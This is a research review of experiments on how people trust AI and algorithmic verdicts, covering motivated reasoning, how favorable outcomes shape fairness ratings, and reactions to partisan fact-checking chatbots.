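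Kahan argues that careful thinkers are more politically biased, and some studies had suggested the same. Comparing people with a Bayesian standard can change that conclusion. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured how far people's revised political beliefs were from those an unbiased Bayesian would hold. They found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified politically biased departures from that standard, and consistent evidence that more analytic people ended up closer to it.

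The critics have shown that much of the evidence is ambiguous, but they have not shown that motives play no role. An inflated prior can result from years of motivated reasoning, so an experiment that treats every prior as unbiased will underestimate the bias.

### An experiment that takes prior beliefs out of the picture

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to give people welcome and unwelcome news that should not change a Bayesian's trust at all. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, describes an online experiment with 987 Americans who passed its attention checks. For each question it worked like this:

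1. Participants guess a number, choosing a value that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. This is the median of their beliefs.
2. The computer picks one of two sources at random. True News is always right and Fake News is always wrong.
3. The source tells participants whether the answer is above or below their guess, without revealing which source it is.
4. Participants rate the probability that the message came from True News, from 0 to 10 out of 10.

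One question gave the US rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. Thaler assumed that Republicans would rather believe that crime rose under Obama and that Democrats would rather believe that it fell. Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and reads that the answer is higher. If the source is True News, it sends this message only when the answer is above 60, which the participant has just said is 50% likely. If the source is Fake News, it sends the same message only when the answer is below 60, which is also 50% likely. The message is equally probable from either source:

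P("higher" | True News) / P("higher" | Fake News) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

A participant who thought the sources equally likely before the message should still think so afterward, whether it said "higher" or "lower". The person who gave the insurance claim a 50% chance was in the same position, but Thaler creates it deliberately by building the message around each participant's own guess. Because the message contains no information about its source, this holds even if the guess is wildly wrong or the participant is generally too slow to learn from evidence.

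Thaler represents a motivated reasoner with one extra term in Bayes' rule. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and taking logarithms turns the rule into a sum:

log odds of True News after the message = log odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × motive

The likelihood ratio is the fraction above, and its logarithm is zero. The motive term is positive when the person would like the message to be true and negative when they would not. φ measures how susceptible the person is to this motive. If φ is zero, the person is a Bayesian and their trust does not change. If φ is greater than zero, they trust welcome messages more.

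Participants rated messages that favored their party 9.1 percentage points (standard error 0.6) more likely to come from True News than messages that went against it. Ratings averaged about 57%, so welcome messages received roughly 62% and unwelcome ones 53%. Ratings on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. The gap was larger among stronger partisans and appeared on eight of the nine political topics. Participants also gave more credence to messages suggesting they had done better than others on the quiz.

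Participants even trusted Fake News more than True News on political topics, by 6 points. If a participant guesses 60 when the true rate is 53, True News tells them the rate is lower than their guess and Fake News tells them it is higher. If wishful thinking pushed their guess up, the false message is the one they want to hear. Participants did not trust Fake News more on neutral questions.

Better guesses and ratings raised participants' chance of winning a $10 bonus, which gave them some reason to be careful. Half of them could revise their guesses, and these people moved more readily in the direction of welcome messages. This suggests that they believed what they had reported and weren't just using the ratings to cheer for their party. The result also held among people whose guess lay exactly halfway between their own upper and lower bounds, so misunderstanding the word "median" doesn't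 explain it. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main findings.

A harder explanation to rule out is that participants typed a hasty guess, then thought harder when they saw the message and moved toward a more partisan view they already held. Someone who guesses 55 but on reflection believes 60 has a good reason to trust the message "higher". Thaler found no sign that people thought longer about good news. They spent 14.6 seconds on pages with welcome messages and 14.8 on pages with unwelcome ones. People in Ditto and Lopez's saliva test did spend longer on the bad result, but motivated trust evidently doesn't require that extra scrutiny.

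The 9-point gap is small compared with the 34 points that Bayes' rule alone produced in the insurance example. The settings are too different for a strict comparison, but the figures show how easily reasonable doubt could obscure the bias in an ordinary study, or be mistaken for it.

People do not always trust news more because it is welcome. Thaler's *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) examined news that is pleasant but not political, such as falling rates of death from childhood cancer, and found that a wish to think well of the world played a negligible role. Barron's *Belief updating* (2020) tested whether people learn more from good news than from bad when only money is at stake. It found no such asymmetry, and people's conclusions were close to Bayesian on average. Thaler counts three earlier experiments that found a good-news effect with informative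 signals and five, including Barron's, that did not. An AI verdict that touches a person's politics or their opinion of their own abilities therefore seems more likely to produce motivated trust than one that only costs them money. Most real verdicts that matter, such as a rejected job application, both cost people money and touch their politics or their opinion of their abilities.

### Do people believe their own reasons?

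Another way to look for a motive is to penalize people for acting on it. For *Sincere or motivated?*, Zhang and Rand (2023) recruited 1,605 Democrats and 1,601 Republicans to judge whether ten nonpolitical headlines were true, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated each headline, saw the rating of another person, and then rated the headline again. The other person was described either as a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden or as a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump. The advice was always the average rating of professional fact-checkers, so following it was the best choice.

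Some participants could earn up to $10 for their final rating, and others up to one cent. Zhang and Rand reasoned that people who reject good advice because they dislike siding with the other party should do so less often when up to $10 is at stake. People who sincerely think the other party's voters are bad at judging news should reject the advice just as often, because they think doing so protects their money.

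Democrats moved less toward the advice when it came from a Republican. Republicans showed no significant difference. Raising the stakes did not shrink the Democrats' bias, although the researchers had expected it to. Democrats also said that members of their own party were better at the task, even when offered a $10 reward for accuracy. In fact, the two parties' first ratings were almost equally accurate. But when participants read that the other party's members had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, they shifted their estimates toward that party by about 19 points.

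Zhang and Rand conclude that the bias came from sincere but mistaken beliefs. This rules out fairly well the possibility that people knew the advice was good and turned it down anyway. It is much weaker evidence against motivated trust, which is sincere by definition. The Democrats might have come to think poorly of Republicans' judgment because they wanted to, and Zhang and Rand acknowledge that their results don't show how the beliefs formed. In Kunda's account, people can also stay biased while trying to be accurate, as Thaler's participants did with money at stake. Zhang and Rand add that $10 may have been too little.

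Their finding about feedback is more encouraging, and *Facts Over Partisanship* examines the same point over time. In its three experiments, people repeatedly received messages from sources on their own side or the other side and could learn from outside feedback which sources were reliable. According to its subtitle, "Evidence-Based Updating of Trust in Partisan Sources", people adjusted their trust based on the evidence.

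Little and Nunnari devised a test that uses realistic information and does not require questions with a correct answer. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a person learns a set of facts should not affect what they end up believing. But if learning one fact gives people a motive that distorts how they read the next, the order will matter. In their first study, participants read about US ballot proposals and learned which party's figures endorsed them, either before or after reading reasons for and against. Endorsements had a large influence, more than twice that of a favorable reason. But they had no more influence when they came first, so there was no sign that party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons.

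In the second study, participants had to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they learned their side before reading the same information, the difference grew to nearly 12%.

Anyone contesting an AI's decision, such as a homeowner preparing an appeal, is collecting arguments for one side, and so is a claims department preparing to oppose the appeal. Little and Nunnari's results suggest that writing the appeal could make the homeowner's view of the AI less accurate, even if their first reaction was reasonable.

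### Testing motivated trust in an AI

No known experiment uses Thaler's design with an AI as the source. The closest is a small study by Manghi, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*. In a laboratory in Rome, 76 participants classified 30 news items as true or false. They earned €5 for each correct answer on three randomly chosen items. For the last ten items, they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the item was true.

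Participants tended to accept false news that suited their politics and reject true news that didn't, and this tendency was stronger in the part of the study with AI estimates. But they did not seem to distrust the AI selectively, since they disregarded its weaker estimates whether or not these suited their politics. Everyone went through the parts in the same order, with different news items in each, so the study can't firmly establish what the AI changed. Participants also knew nothing about the AI's accuracy and had their own prior views about the news, so the Bayesian explanation is still possible.

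An AI version of Thaler's design would be simple to run. Participants could take a short writing test and guess how many of 100 other test-takers they had beaten, choosing a number that was equally likely to be too high or too low. An AI system would then tell them whether they had done better or worse than their guess. They would know that a coin toss had selected either a system that is always right or one that is always wrong, and they would bet on which one had judged them. If they trusted the system more after "better" than after "worse", the extra trust would be motivated. Because the two systems are equally likely to be selected, each participant has the same chance of hearing "better" or "worse" whatever the truth, so the people who get good news don't differ systematically from those who get bad news.

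To test whether people respond differently to AI, researchers could tell half the participants that the two sources were human examiners. To separate interests from beliefs, they could give some participants a bonus that depends on the true answer to a neutral question, and reveal it only after they guessed. Participants could also choose whether to let the verdict stand or pay for a second one, which would measure reliance as well as trust. If answers varied about as much as in Thaler's experiment, 200 people answering nine questions each would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, small enough to detect a gap half the size of the original.

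A null result would not rule out bias among real users. Participants would know exactly how each system behaves, whereas real users have only a vague idea of an AI's record, and under Kunda's account bias should be greatest when the evidence is vague. Little and Nunnari's order test could address this case. For example, loan applicants could all read the same mixed record of an AI's past decisions, some before learning the verdict on their own application and some after. If the approved and rejected applicants disagreed more about the AI when the verdict came first, the verdict must have changed how they read the record.

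### What a study must show

A difference between how people treat welcome and unwelcome AI outputs is good evidence of motivated trust when:

- both kinds of output are equally accurate, and participants have the same information about that accuracy;
- chance, not the participants' own merits or choices, determines who gets the welcome output;
- prior beliefs can't explain the difference, either because participants thought both outputs equally likely or because the gap exceeds what Bayes' rule predicts from their measured priors;
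- the difference follows the motive, growing when people care more about the answer and disappearing on neutral questions;
- participants stand by their judgments when accuracy pays, so that they are not just protesting or arguing a case;
- if the study measures checking or rejection instead of trust, it allows for the different costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting each output.

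## Do people rate an AI as fairer when it decides in their favor?

People do rate an algorithm as fairer after it decides in their favor, even when chance alone produced the decision. Researchers call this an outcome favorability effect. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested it on workers at Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The site gives some workers a "Masters" qualification, which opens up exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Wang and colleagues told workers that the site was trying out a new algorithm for awarding it. The experiment then went as follows:

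1. Workers read a description of the algorithm and a table of its error rates for different groups of people. They had to answer quiz questions about both correctly before going on.
2. They predicted whether the algorithm would pass or fail them.
3. They entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could examine their past work, and learned that they had passed or failed. In fact there was no algorithm, and the result was random.
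4. They said how far they agreed with six statements about the process, such as "the process described is fair", on a scale from 1 to 7.

Some workers saw a table with nearly equal error rates, between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group, while others saw very unequal rates, including 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Among the 579 workers in the analysis, failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.03 points (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62).

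The workers' own results therefore mattered more than twice as much as evidence that the algorithm treated groups differently. The exact ratio means little, because Wang and colleagues tried only one set of unequal rates, and a wider disparity might have mattered more. The table also didn't show whether an "error" was an undeserved pass or an undeserved fail, so a woman who read that the algorithm made errors for 10.7% of women couldn't tell whether the errors would help or hurt her.

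Even so, judging by these numbers, a company could easily misread its own surveys. If it passed 80% of applicants instead of 40%, its average fairness rating would rise by 0.4 × 1.03 = 0.41 points. Unequal error rates lowered the rating by about the same amount, so a biased algorithm that passed 80% of applicants could score as well as an even-handed one that passed 40%. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who uses user feedback to evaluate an algorithm's fairness must allow for this effect.

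The descriptions varied who had built the algorithm, how much the organization had published about it and whether staff reviewed its decisions. Together, these details explained less than 1% of the variation in fairness ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that some workers didn't believe the descriptions or didn't know what to make of them.

Workers with more than a bachelor's degree gave almost the same ratings whether they passed or failed, while the outcome affected ratings most among those without a bachelor's degree. This pattern may not hold up, because only 70 workers had the higher degrees and the researchers tested many such combinations. If it does, it would suggest that education protects against the bias, which Cefala and colleagues did not find in their news quiz.

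### Workers who expected to fail

Most of the workers (426) had predicted that they would pass, so they had reason to be surprised if they failed. The other 153 had predicted that they would fail. Even among these 153, those who failed rated the algorithm as less fair than those who passed did (p = 0.02), which suggests that surprise does not fully explain the lower ratings.

The lowest ratings came from workers who expected to fail and then failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers may have had a poor opinion of such algorithms from the start. One of them complained that "being a woman over 54 years of age" put her at two disadvantages. That would explain why workers who expected to fail gave lower ratings overall, by about 0.7 points, but not why the result made a difference within this group. Chance had decided who passed, so those who failed should have started with much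 the same opinion as those who passed.

The woman's comment does point to a rational explanation, though. Workers predicted what the algorithm would do, which is not the same as what they deserved. Suppose a worker is sure that she deserves to pass, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the algorithm is biased against people like her. A biased algorithm would fail her 90% of the time and an unbiased one 10% of the time. Her overall chance of failing is then:

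0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

She therefore expects to fail. If she does, the probability that the algorithm is biased rises from 70% to 0.63/0.66, or about 95%. If she passes, it falls to 0.07/0.34, or about 21%. Failing confirms her prediction and gives her good reason to think the algorithm unfair. A worker who expected to fail because of sloppy past work should instead think slightly better of an algorithm that detected the problem. The experiment can't distinguish these two kinds of worker, because workers gave only a prediction. Also asking them whether they deserved the qualification would have helped.

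Low ratings may also have been partly strategic. The workers believed that the site might adopt the algorithm, so those who had just failed had a reason to discourage it. Workers also received no reward for accurate ratings.

The experiment shows that a random result changes how fair people say an algorithm is, and that surprise alone can't explain the change. It doesn't measure how much of the change was motivated.

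### Fairness and accuracy

It also leaves open whether failing changed what workers believed about the algorithm's accuracy, which is what motivated trust is about. A fair procedure isn't necessarily an accurate one. Tossing a coin for the last place on a course is fair, but it doesn't find the best candidate. A lender's system might predict very accurately who will repay a loan by looking at where people live, and a rejected applicant could believe that it is usually right but still consider it unfair.

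Two of the six statements that Wang and colleagues used were close to being about accuracy: whether the process would "make mistakes" and whether it would lead to "great hiring decisions". The researchers combined all six answers into a single score, but the answers tended to go together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.91). Workers who called the process fairer therefore probably also expected it to make fewer mistakes, though this evidence is indirect at best.

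In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) asked about trust separately, in real university courses. Students at a German university entered their preferences among presentation or project topics, then learned which topic they had been given. In some courses, the lecturer announced that an AI had allocated the topics and that the lecturer had no say. In others, the lecturer claimed to have allocated them personally, and took a break of two or three minutes to make this believable. Every course actually used the same conventional matching algorithm, without AI. The analysis covered 329 students in 39 courses.

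Students who considered their topic favorable rated the process as fairer, trusted the decider more and felt less outrage. Whether they thought the decider was an AI or the lecturer made no detectable difference, and neither did telling them that the process was fair. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.98 for the supposed AI and 4.02 for the lecturer in the groups told that the process was fair, and 3.72 and 4.13 in the groups told nothing about its fairness.

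Many experiments that find no difference are too small to detect one. To address this, Esch and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with a given effect and a model without it. They collected data for four semesters, until the evidence for or against a difference between AI and human deciders was clear. The trust ratings fit a model with no general difference between AI and lecturer about 4 times better than a model with one. They also fit a model in which a favorable topic had the same effect for both deciders about 8 times better than one in which the effect differed. For fairness ratings, the same-effect model fit 11 times better.

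The link between favorable topics and trust is harder to interpret because favorable topics were not assigned at random, and students judged how favorable their topics were after the allocation. A student who disliked the process may have liked the topic less because of it.

The allocation was meant to give students topics they wanted, so getting one was also evidence that the system worked. A fail from Wang and colleagues' algorithm did not show whether that algorithm worked. But one student's topic is weak evidence about how the system served the whole course, since an allocation that disappoints one student may have pleased everyone else.

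### Welcome advice and lying

People have nothing at stake when they rate an AI's fairness, and their ratings may not predict how they behave. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) measured what people did when an AI advised them to lie for money.

In their experiment, 1,817 people each rolled a die in private and reported the number. Each point was worth £0.50, so a report of six was worth £3. The researchers paid a random tenth of the participants the value of their report on top of a fixed fee. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest reports would average 3.5, so a higher average in a large group reveals lying.

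Most participants first read a piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or a profitable lie. To get this advice, Leib and colleagues paid other people to write persuasive texts, and then trained GPT-J, a freely available language model, to produce similar ones. They screened both sets for quality. Some participants learned whether a person or an AI had written their advice, and others learned only that each was equally likely. Those in the second group guessed the source correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. Their reports, and those of people who received no advice, came out as follows:

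| Advice | Average report | Reports of a six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.99 | 21% |
| Honesty, written by an AI | 4.01 | 22% |
| Honesty, written by a person | 3.93 | 19% |
| Lying, written by an AI | 4.60 | 32% |
| Lying, written by a person | 4.59 | 39% |

The AI's advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61, while its advice to be honest had no detectable effect. People who received no advice were already lying, so honest advice could have lowered the average from 3.99 toward 3.5. Human advice worked the same way as AI advice, and the difference between 32% and 39% was not statistically significant. Telling people that the advice came from an AI also made no difference. When people knew this and were advised to lie, their average report was 4.62.

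This fits Kunda's account if the advice to lie gave participants a justification for doing what pays. Participants who knew who had written their advice rated, from 0 to 100, how justifiable it was to report a higher number than they had rolled. The average was 41 after advice to lie and 28 after advice to be honest. But they gave these ratings after reporting their own rolls, so some may have been excusing what they had just done.

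Another possible explanation is that people learned nothing new from the honest advice. Everyone knew they were supposed to report the number on the die, and those who planned to lie had already decided to ignore that rule. The advice to lie did give them new information, because it suggested that lying was acceptable and common. If this is right, people weren't applying a double standard to the two kinds of advice.

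The experiment by Leib and colleagues is about reliance, not trust. They didn't ask whether participants thought better of an advisor who told them to lie, and advice about what to do can't be accurate in the way a forecast can.

### AI deciders and human deciders

Wang and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with a human decision-maker. But they cite a survey of 209 people involved in court cases, in which those who got a favorable outcome considered the court officials fairer. Psychologists had studied such effects in workplaces and courts long before anyone tested them with algorithms. It is still unclear whether an AI makes the effect larger or smaller.

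In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) ran six experiments with 2,794 people in total. In the first, 177 students at an Asian university imagined being interns in a dispute with another intern over who should get a job offer and credit for a project. Either a human resources manager with 10 years of experience or an AI system trained on 10 years of personnel data settled the dispute. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair, unbiased and impartial the decider was. In the second experiment, 421 American adults responded to a similar dispute, this time over a bonus.

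Losing the dispute lowered the manager's fairness rating by 1.84 points in the first experiment and 2.35 in the second, but lowered the AI's by only 0.89 and 1.51. People who had won rated the AI and the manager similarly, while people who had lost rated the AI as fairer, by 0.72 and 0.53 points. In two more experiments, people imagined that they had caused a car accident on the way to work. They considered the AI fairer than the manager when the decision was to fire them, but not when it was to suspend them or let them off.

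All of these people were imagining a decision, but in a further experiment, 218 students received an unfavorable one. They practiced clicking on dots as fast as possible, and then either an AI or a research assistant supposedly judged their performance. Every student had to complete five more practice rounds, however well they had done. Those judged by the AI again rated the decision as fairer. Choi and Chao linked this more to the belief that an AI is unemotional than to the belief that it is objective. *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* also found that people expected an AI to be more impartial than a human, even though most of them preferred a human to decide how to allocate resources.

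The AI's advantage may not be robust. In the last of the six experiments, 1,092 people imagined being refused a bonus, and some of them first read that AI systems can learn human biases from past decisions. These readers did not rate the AI as significantly fairer than a manager. But their ratings of the AI didn't differ significantly from those of people who weren't warned, so it is unclear how much the warning affected ratings.

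*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) found a different pattern in ten studies of how consumers react when a company accepts or rejects them. People reacted less positively when an algorithm accepted them than when a human did, but the difference was smaller for rejections. Managers had predicted otherwise, and Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, says companies often worry about how customers will take bad news from an algorithm.

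Yalcin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people explain good and bad news about themselves. When a person accepts their application, people can easily credit their own merits, but this is harder when an algorithm accepts it. A rejection is easy to blame on the decider, whether human or machine. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms* describes one of the studies, in which every participant applied to a country club and got in. Participants felt better about the club when a real person named Sam had reviewed their application than when a machine had. An algorithm with a cartoon face, also named Sam, got about the same reaction as the real person. Puntoni finds this ironic because people expect algorithms to be more objective than humans, so an algorithm's approval ought to be the greater compliment.

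The two sets of results seem to conflict, since Choi and Chao found that the decider mattered after bad news, while Yalcin and colleagues found that it mattered mainly after good news. Choi and Chao discuss an earlier result like Yalcin and colleagues' and propose that the pattern depends on what people stand to gain or lose. Applicants to a club or a bank hope to gain something new, whereas the employees in Choi and Chao's scenarios risked losing their standing in an organization they already belonged to. This explanation fits the employee facing dismissal well, but it fits the first two experiments less well because a job offer and a bonus are also things to gain.

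The studies also measured different things. Choi and Chao asked whether the decider was fair and impartial. In a summary by Rotterdam School of Management, Yalcin explains that the paper tests how customers evaluate the company. Someone could like the club better because they enjoyed a personal welcome more than an automated one, without thinking the person was a fairer judge. An experiment that asked the same people both questions, about both gains and losses, could show which explanation is right.

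Choi and Chao's experiments and Yalcin and colleagues' studies both found a smaller difference between reactions to good and bad news when the decider was an AI. In Choi and Chao's experiments, this was because bad news lowered the decider's rating less when it came from an AI. In Yalcin and colleagues' studies, it was because good news pleased people less when it came from an algorithm. Esch and colleagues found no difference between deciders, and Leib and colleagues found that people responded alike to AI and human advice. Because none of these comparisons found a larger effect for AI, the favorability effect looks like a general reaction to being judged, whether by a person or a machine.

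However, these experiments mostly compared reactions to verdicts labeled as coming from an AI or a person. Participants received one verdict and could not question it. With a real chatbot, they could have asked again until they got a more favorable answer, which is much harder to do with a manager or a lecturer. AI might therefore make motivated trust easier to act on, even if people first react to an AI's verdict as they would to a person's.

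People who react less strongly to bad news from an AI are not necessarily judging it better. Choi and Chao found that people who thought the AI was fairer were also more willing to accept its unfavorable decisions. Choi and Chao warn that this could lead people to accept discrimination from an AI that they would have challenged in a human. For example, an employee who loses a bonus because of a biased system may be too quick to assume that the decision was impartial.

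## Do people trust an AI more when it agrees with their politics or prior judgment?

People tend to trust an AI somewhat more when its judgment supports what they already believe, but the effect is small in most experiments and absent in several. Unlike the workers, students and employees who rated AI deciders, someone who reads an AI's verdict on a news story or a stranger's court case usually has nothing to gain or lose from it, and will mostly welcome it if it agrees with their beliefs.

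### An AI that flags a judge or a loan manager

Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, tested for what they call a belief alignment effect, in which people think better of an AI when its verdict fits their moral and political views, whatever they think of AI in general. In three preregistered experiments, 804 people read short stories about a bank or a court that uses a reliable AI system to look for unusual patterns in its staff's decisions. In one story, the system flags a loan manager who has rejected mortgage requests from same-sex couples unusually often. In another, it flags a judge who has sided much more often than average with people suing companies over pollution. The first verdict should appeal to liberals and the second to conservatives.

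Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the person should be investigated, that they trusted the AI's judgment and that the AI was being fair. They also rated their own politics and answered 20 questions about AI in general, so Liu and Moore could separate the effect of the verdict's politics from the effect of liking or disliking AI.

The first two experiments used the same stories, but each participant judged more than one story in the first experiment and only one in the second. The table gives the belief alignment effects, with 95% intervals in brackets.

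| Response | Experiment 1 (201 people) | Experiment 2 (301 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person should be investigated | 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) | 0.19 (0.00 to 0.37) |
| Trust in the AI's judgment | 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.28) | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.38) |
| The AI is being fair | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.28) | 0.24 (0.06 to 0.41) |

The units are standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. The 0.20 for trust means that for a participant one standard deviation more conservative than average, trust shifted by 0.20 standard deviations in favor of the conservative verdict over the liberal one, or a little under 0.2 points on the five-point scale.

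Liu and Moore report that in the first experiment the effect was clear only for investigating the person, but in the second it appeared for all three responses. The experiments differ less than this suggests, because their estimates for trust are 0.13 and 0.20, with intervals that overlap almost completely. One interval includes zero and the other just excludes it. Liu and Moore also suspect that their measure of politics was too crude, since people can be right-wing on economic policy and still support gay rights.

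In the third experiment, they therefore asked 302 people directly how they felt about LGBTQ+ rights and environmental protection. Each story now ended with an investigation under way, and participants said whether the judge or loan manager should be suspended until it finished. Belief alignment affected support for suspension in both the LGBTQ+ stories (0.22) and the environmental ones (0.29). It also affected how fair people considered the use of AI for this purpose (0.18 and 0.16) and the AI's recommendation (0.13 and 0.12). The effect on trust was 0.12 in the LGBTQ+ stories, with an interval that reached zero, and 0.04 in the environmental ones, which was too small to detect. A positive general attitude to AI predicted trust at least twice as strongly as belief alignment did.

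The effect on trust was therefore the weakest and least regular, and the stronger effect on suspension can be explained by participants' views of the offense rather than of the AI. A participant could fully believe the AI's statistics about the judge but oppose suspension because they saw nothing wrong with siding with victims of pollution.

Liu and Moore found a stronger effect among liberals, although they had predicted a stronger one among conservatives, citing research that links conservatism with rigid thinking. In the first experiment, the average participant was 0.59 standard deviations more willing to act on a liberal verdict than on a conservative one. The estimated difference was 0.59 + 0.31 = 0.90 for someone one standard deviation to the left of average and 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 for someone equally far to the right, so even the more conservative person was more willing to act on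 the liberal verdict.

But this person was only slightly right of center. About 61% of the participants in that experiment placed themselves left of center and only 20% right of center, so someone one standard deviation to the right of average scored about 4.6 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Many people, whatever their politics, may also think turning away same-sex couples is worse than favoring people who sue polluters. The result is therefore weak evidence that liberals are more biased.

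Liu and Moore note that belief alignment effects can reflect rational thinking, so this result may not be evidence of bias. Someone who believes that banks often discriminate against same-sex couples has reason to find the first verdict more plausible than the second, and the experiments didn't measure how common participants thought each kind of prejudice was.

### Advice that matches a stereotype

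People may also show selective adherence by following an AI's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) studied this in the Netherlands. Its scenario was inspired by the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher whose employer fired her because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation.

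Participants played school board members who had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had, but all read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation.

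In the first study, most of the 605 citizens relied on the written evaluation. Only 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did so when it came from consultants. This is evidence against automation bias, at least when a person has also written an assessment.

In the second study, the teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname for half the participants and a Moroccan one, El Amrani, for the other half. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed her when her name was Dutch and 12.3% when it was Moroccan. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as support for selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The p-value is .042 in a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and .083 in the usual two-sided test. When the researchers excluded participants who had not read the task properly,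 the rates fell to 7% and 9.5%, and the difference was no longer significant.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had also expected the bias to be worse with an algorithm, because its apparent neutrality might give people an excuse to act on their prejudices. They found no sign of this. The Moroccan name raised dismissals from 10.6% to 11.6% when the score came from an algorithm, and from 6.2% to 12.9% when it came from consultants. The increase was larger with consultants, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance (p = .147).

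The design also leaves open whether the score contributed to the bias, because only the lowest-scoring teacher ever had a Moroccan name. Participants may have believed her score more readily because it fit a stereotype, or they may have been more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score. Giving the Moroccan name to a high-scoring teacher in some versions would have shown which explanation was right.

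The third study repeated the task with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority's algorithm had used nationality to help select benefit claims for extra checks, and officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those of Moroccan, Turkish or Antillean origin. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Among the 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, the earlier pattern reversed. They were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan name, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants.

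The civil servants also followed the score less often when it came from an algorithm (about 5% of the time) than when it came from consultants (about 8%). Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, this difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. This is plausible, since many participants brought up the scandal themselves. But the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in other ways. All of them saw a version of the task in which the lowest-scoring teacher had the best written evaluation, which made dismissing her harder to justify. Participants may also have been anxious not to look prejudiced in a survey, which could have produced the same result even if they treated real cases no differently.

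Real decisions can show a pattern that surveys miss. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study by Stevenson of pretrial decisions in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. But court records alone can't rule out that the cases differed in ways the scores did not capture.

### Chatbots with a political leaning

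The AI in all these experiments had no political leaning. Some chatbots have a reputation for one, and people increasingly ask them to check the news. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots on the same OpenAI model. One searched only left-leaning outlets, such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other searched only right-leaning outlets, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each was instructed to reflect the principles of its side and to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. Participants rated their trust in a political headline from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about it and rated it again.

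In the first of two experiments, with 412 people, a chatbot's correct verdict raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points on average and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. A chatbot that shared the user's political leaning raised trust in true headlines slightly more than one that didn't. In randomly chosen pairs, the like-minded chatbot produced the larger rise 11 percentage points more often than the opposing one. For false headlines, the chatbot's politics made no detectable difference.

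*AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), a post on the London School of Economics blog USAPP, describes an experiment with realistic but fictional social media posts. The researcher randomly varied which kind of fact-check people saw, if any. According to the post, AI fact-checks may do more than traditional ones to discourage Republicans from engaging with false posts.

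However, people also followed He and colleagues' chatbots when the chatbots were wrong. When a chatbot wrongly labeled a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. The participants were fairly impartial about the chatbots' politics, but they were not good at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

Results are less encouraging for a chatbot that people already know. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined nearly 1.7 million fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to the AI systems Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

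The researchers then showed fact-checks by both systems to 1,592 Americans. On the whole, the checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a check when they knew it came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity.

Participants in the study by He et al. had to infer each chatbot's politics from a list of its news sources and from its answers. Grok has a famous owner and has been publicized for years as an "anti-woke" alternative to other chatbots, while Perplexity has no comparable political image. This could explain why an unfamiliar chatbot's leaning had little effect and the name Grok had a larger one.

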